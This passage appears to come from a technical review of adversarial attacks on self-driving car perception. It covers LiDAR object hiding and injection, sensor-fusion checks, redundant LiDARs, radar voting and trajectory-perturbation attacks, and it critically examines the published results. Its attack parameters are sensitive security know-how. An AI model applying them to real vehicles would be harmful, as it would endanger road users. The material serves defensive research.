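A camera box has no effect without a matching LiDAR cluster. The neural detectors that run alongside this process also need LiDAR points. PointPainting, for example, adds image information to each point. If an attack removes an object's points, the system can't use the camera's detection of that object, even when the detection is correct.

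This is the "both sensors must agree" rule from the earlier example, and it fails in the same way here. But it should reject some false clusters, since a clump of points on an empty road has no matching camera box. Yoshida and colleagues designed their simulator to test false objects as well, and they list sudden braking as a safety event to measure. They report only collisions, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether the camera prevents false braking.

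If the rule were changed so that a camera detection alone could stop the car, a picture of a car on a poster might stop it too. A possible compromise is to treat missing LiDAR points as a warning, and slow down when the camera reports an obstacle but the LiDAR returns unusually few points from that direction.

### Several LiDARs

Many self-driving cars carry more than one LiDAR, but most published attacks assume a single one. In *Effects of Redundant LiDAR Sensors on Object Hiding Attacks*, Lee, Flinchbaugh and colleagues (2025) compared setups with one, two and three LiDARs in a simulator. The two-LiDAR setup had the second sensor 7 centimetres above or below the first, and the three-LiDAR setup had the extra sensors about 55 centimetres to either side. Autoware, an open-source driving system, merges the point clouds into one before it looks for objects, so a working LiDAR can fill gaps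 in another's data.

The attack always altered the central LiDAR alone. One version moved up to 400 points on each object to positions 1 to 3 metres behind it, and the other deleted all points in a sector up to 40 degrees wide. With the strongest version of each attack, the share of vehicles hidden from Autoware's CenterPoint detector fell by the following amounts compared with a single LiDAR:

| Attack | Two LiDARs | Three LiDARs |
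|---|---|---|
| Points moved behind the object | about 75% | about 83% |
| Points in a sector deleted | about 65% | about 83% |

When the attack moved 400 points per object, the detector found about 30 percent of the vehicles with one LiDAR and more than 99 percent with two or three. These figures don't quite fit the table. If the attack hid up to 70 percent of the vehicles with one LiDAR, a 75 percent reduction would still leave roughly 17 percent hidden, rather than less than 1 percent. Lee and colleagues may have matched boxes more strictly in one calculation than in the other, but the benefit of adding LiDARs was large in both.

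The results for pedestrians are too weak to use. With one LiDAR, the detector found fewer than 5 percent of them even without an attack, probably because the simulated pedestrians looked unlike those in its training data.

The extra LiDARs had almost exactly the same view as the central one, which favours the defence. On a real car, some sensors cover only the front, the rear or one side, so an object may be visible to just one of them. Lee and colleagues did not attack several LiDARs at once, and they know of no published attack that does so in a coordinated way. An attacker would have to reach every sensor that sees the object.

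They also did not test injection, where merging the clouds should help much less because the false points stay in the merged cloud and points from the other sensors cannot cancel them. To reject the false object, the software would have to compare the clouds before merging them and detect that another LiDAR's beams passed through it. The same comparison could help registration by exposing a false wall that appears in only one LiDAR's cloud. None of the localization attacks described earlier was tested against such a check.

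### What could radar add?

With a third kind of sensor, the system can take a majority vote. Suppose a radar performs as well as the camera in the earlier example, makes independent errors and is not under attack. If two of the three sensors must agree, the LiDAR attack hides a real car in 17 percent of cases and creates a false one in 4 percent. Neither figure is as low as the best two-sensor result, but both are far below the 90 percent failure rates in the table.

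Real radar is less precise than this. Khan and colleagues note that it works well in fog and rain and measures speed directly, but resolves direction more coarsely than a camera or LiDAR. The speed measurement could be its main advantage against LiDAR attacks. When false LiDAR detections made a stopped vehicle seem to accelerate towards the car, a radar would still have measured the real vehicle's speed.

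No published study seems to have tested whether radar prevents failures caused by altered LiDAR scans. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tests eight attacks on camera images and three on radar data, one sensor at a time, and measures detection and depth estimation, but it doesn't cover LiDAR. Khan and colleagues also cite an attack by Zhu and others in which physical objects interfered with LiDAR, camera and radar together and got past the checks between them, so a majority vote among sensors doesn't guarantee protection either.

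Some cars also have a separate emergency braking system that uses radar or ultrasound. Cao and colleagues consider it an unreliable backup and cite tests in which such systems in popular car models failed to prevent a crash 60 percent of the time.

### A false trajectory that distorts the scan

An attacker can also use another sensor to corrupt the LiDAR data. Before any detector runs, the software corrects each scan for the car's own motion, so a false estimate of that motion puts points in the wrong places even when the LiDAR measures them correctly. In *Fooling LiDAR Perception via Adversarial Trajectory Perturbation*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2021) studied what happens when an attacker slightly alters a motion estimate that comes partly from satellite positioning.

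They divided each sweep into 100 packets, each covering 3.6 degrees. If Pₙ is the set of points in packet n and Tₙ is the car's estimated movement at that moment, the corrected scan is

T₀P₀, T₁P₁, …, T₉₉P₉₉

joined into one cloud. The attack replaces each Tₙ with Tₙ + δₙ. Because the corrected scan depends smoothly on these values, PGD can calculate which small errors in the trajectory would do the most damage to a detector.

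Li and colleagues limited position errors to 10 centimetres and changes in the rotation values to 0.01, or about 0.6 degrees. For comparison, they also added random noise of similar size, and they tried both the attack and the noise on individual points. The table shows the AP of the detector PointRCNN for the easiest cars in nuScenes, which was 47.4 without an attack. The random-noise results come from the paper and its supplement.

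| What changes | Random noise | Chosen by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Individual points | 30.1 | 16.4 |
| Car's position during the sweep | 17.0 | 11.7 |
| Car's orientation during the sweep | 12.3 | 2.4 |
| Position and orientation | 5.7 | 0.2 |

Random noise in the trajectory did much more harm than random noise in the points. Trajectory noise moves all the points in a packet together, so their errors don't average out. A car 4 metres long, seen from the side at 20 metres, spans about three packets, and the noise shifts the parts of the car in different packets relative to each other. Orientation errors are worse because the displacement they cause grows with distance. An error of 0.6 degrees moves a point 30 metres away by about 30 centimetres.

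Random noise alone accounts for almost nine tenths of the largest loss. About a third of the noise values exceeded the attacker's limit, so the noise wasn't strictly smaller than the attack. Still, the experiment mainly shows that detection depends on accurate motion correction, and the attacker's search adds comparatively little to the loss.

The same false trajectories also worked on a detector not used in the search, a version of PointPillars. On nuScenes, its mAP fell from 35.4 to 14.8, its AP for cars from 80.0 to 45.0, and its AP for pedestrians from 66.9 to 18.6.

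PointRCNN may have lost some of its AP because its boxes moved with the points. Li and colleagues also tested a smooth position error that follows a cubic curve, which lowered PointRCNN's AP to 12.5. Such an error moves all the points on one car by nearly the same amount. If a perfect box for an ordinary-sized car moves 10 centimetres along each of the three axes, its overlap with the true box falls to about 0.74, barely above the required 0.7. But displaced boxes can't explain why the smooth error also lowered the PointPillars version to 20.7 mAP under nuScenes' looser distance limits.

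The timing in the simulation probably exaggerates the danger. nuScenes has labelled scans only every half second, so Li and colleagues treated each sweep as if it took 0.5 seconds instead of 0.05. A position error distorts the scan only if it changes during the sweep. For it to change by 10 centimetres within a real sweep, the estimated velocity would have to be wrong by 2 metres per second. The drift that Autoware's localization followed, 10 centimetres per second, would distort one sweep by only half a centimetre.

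The attack also works only if satellite positions influence the motion correction, and in KISS-ICP and Autoware they don't do so directly. Li and colleagues acknowledge that combining several sources would filter out errors of several metres, but they expect errors of tens of centimetres to pass. They altered the recorded trajectories directly, so they did not test whether false satellite signals could produce errors of the required shape that pass such a filter.

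They also expected the attack to harm registration, pose estimation and mapping less than detection, segmentation, tracking and motion prediction, because the first three can use other position data. They tested only detection. A distorted scan could harm registration, since walls in different packets would no longer fit together.

### Which tasks have researchers tested?

Nearly all the evidence on camera-LiDAR fusion concerns object detection. Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found that few examined fusion.

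The evidence on tracking comes mainly from the two case studies by Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues and the later test of EagerMOT with random detection errors. The Apollo and Autoware simulations cover the whole chain from sensors to driving, but their results are crash counts, which don't show how tracking or prediction contributed. Localization tests have combined LiDAR with inertial or satellite data, but none of the registration and localization attacks described earlier was tested on a system that also used cameras to measure the car's motion.

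No one seems to have tested whether a camera limits the damage that altered LiDAR scans do to segmentation or motion prediction. *Agent-OBJ* notes that related attacks on tracking and segmentation use only camera data and typically ignore consistency between sensors. A camera could plausibly help with segmentation, because raising a road point to the height of the pavement in the LiDAR scan doesn't change the road's colour or texture in the image.
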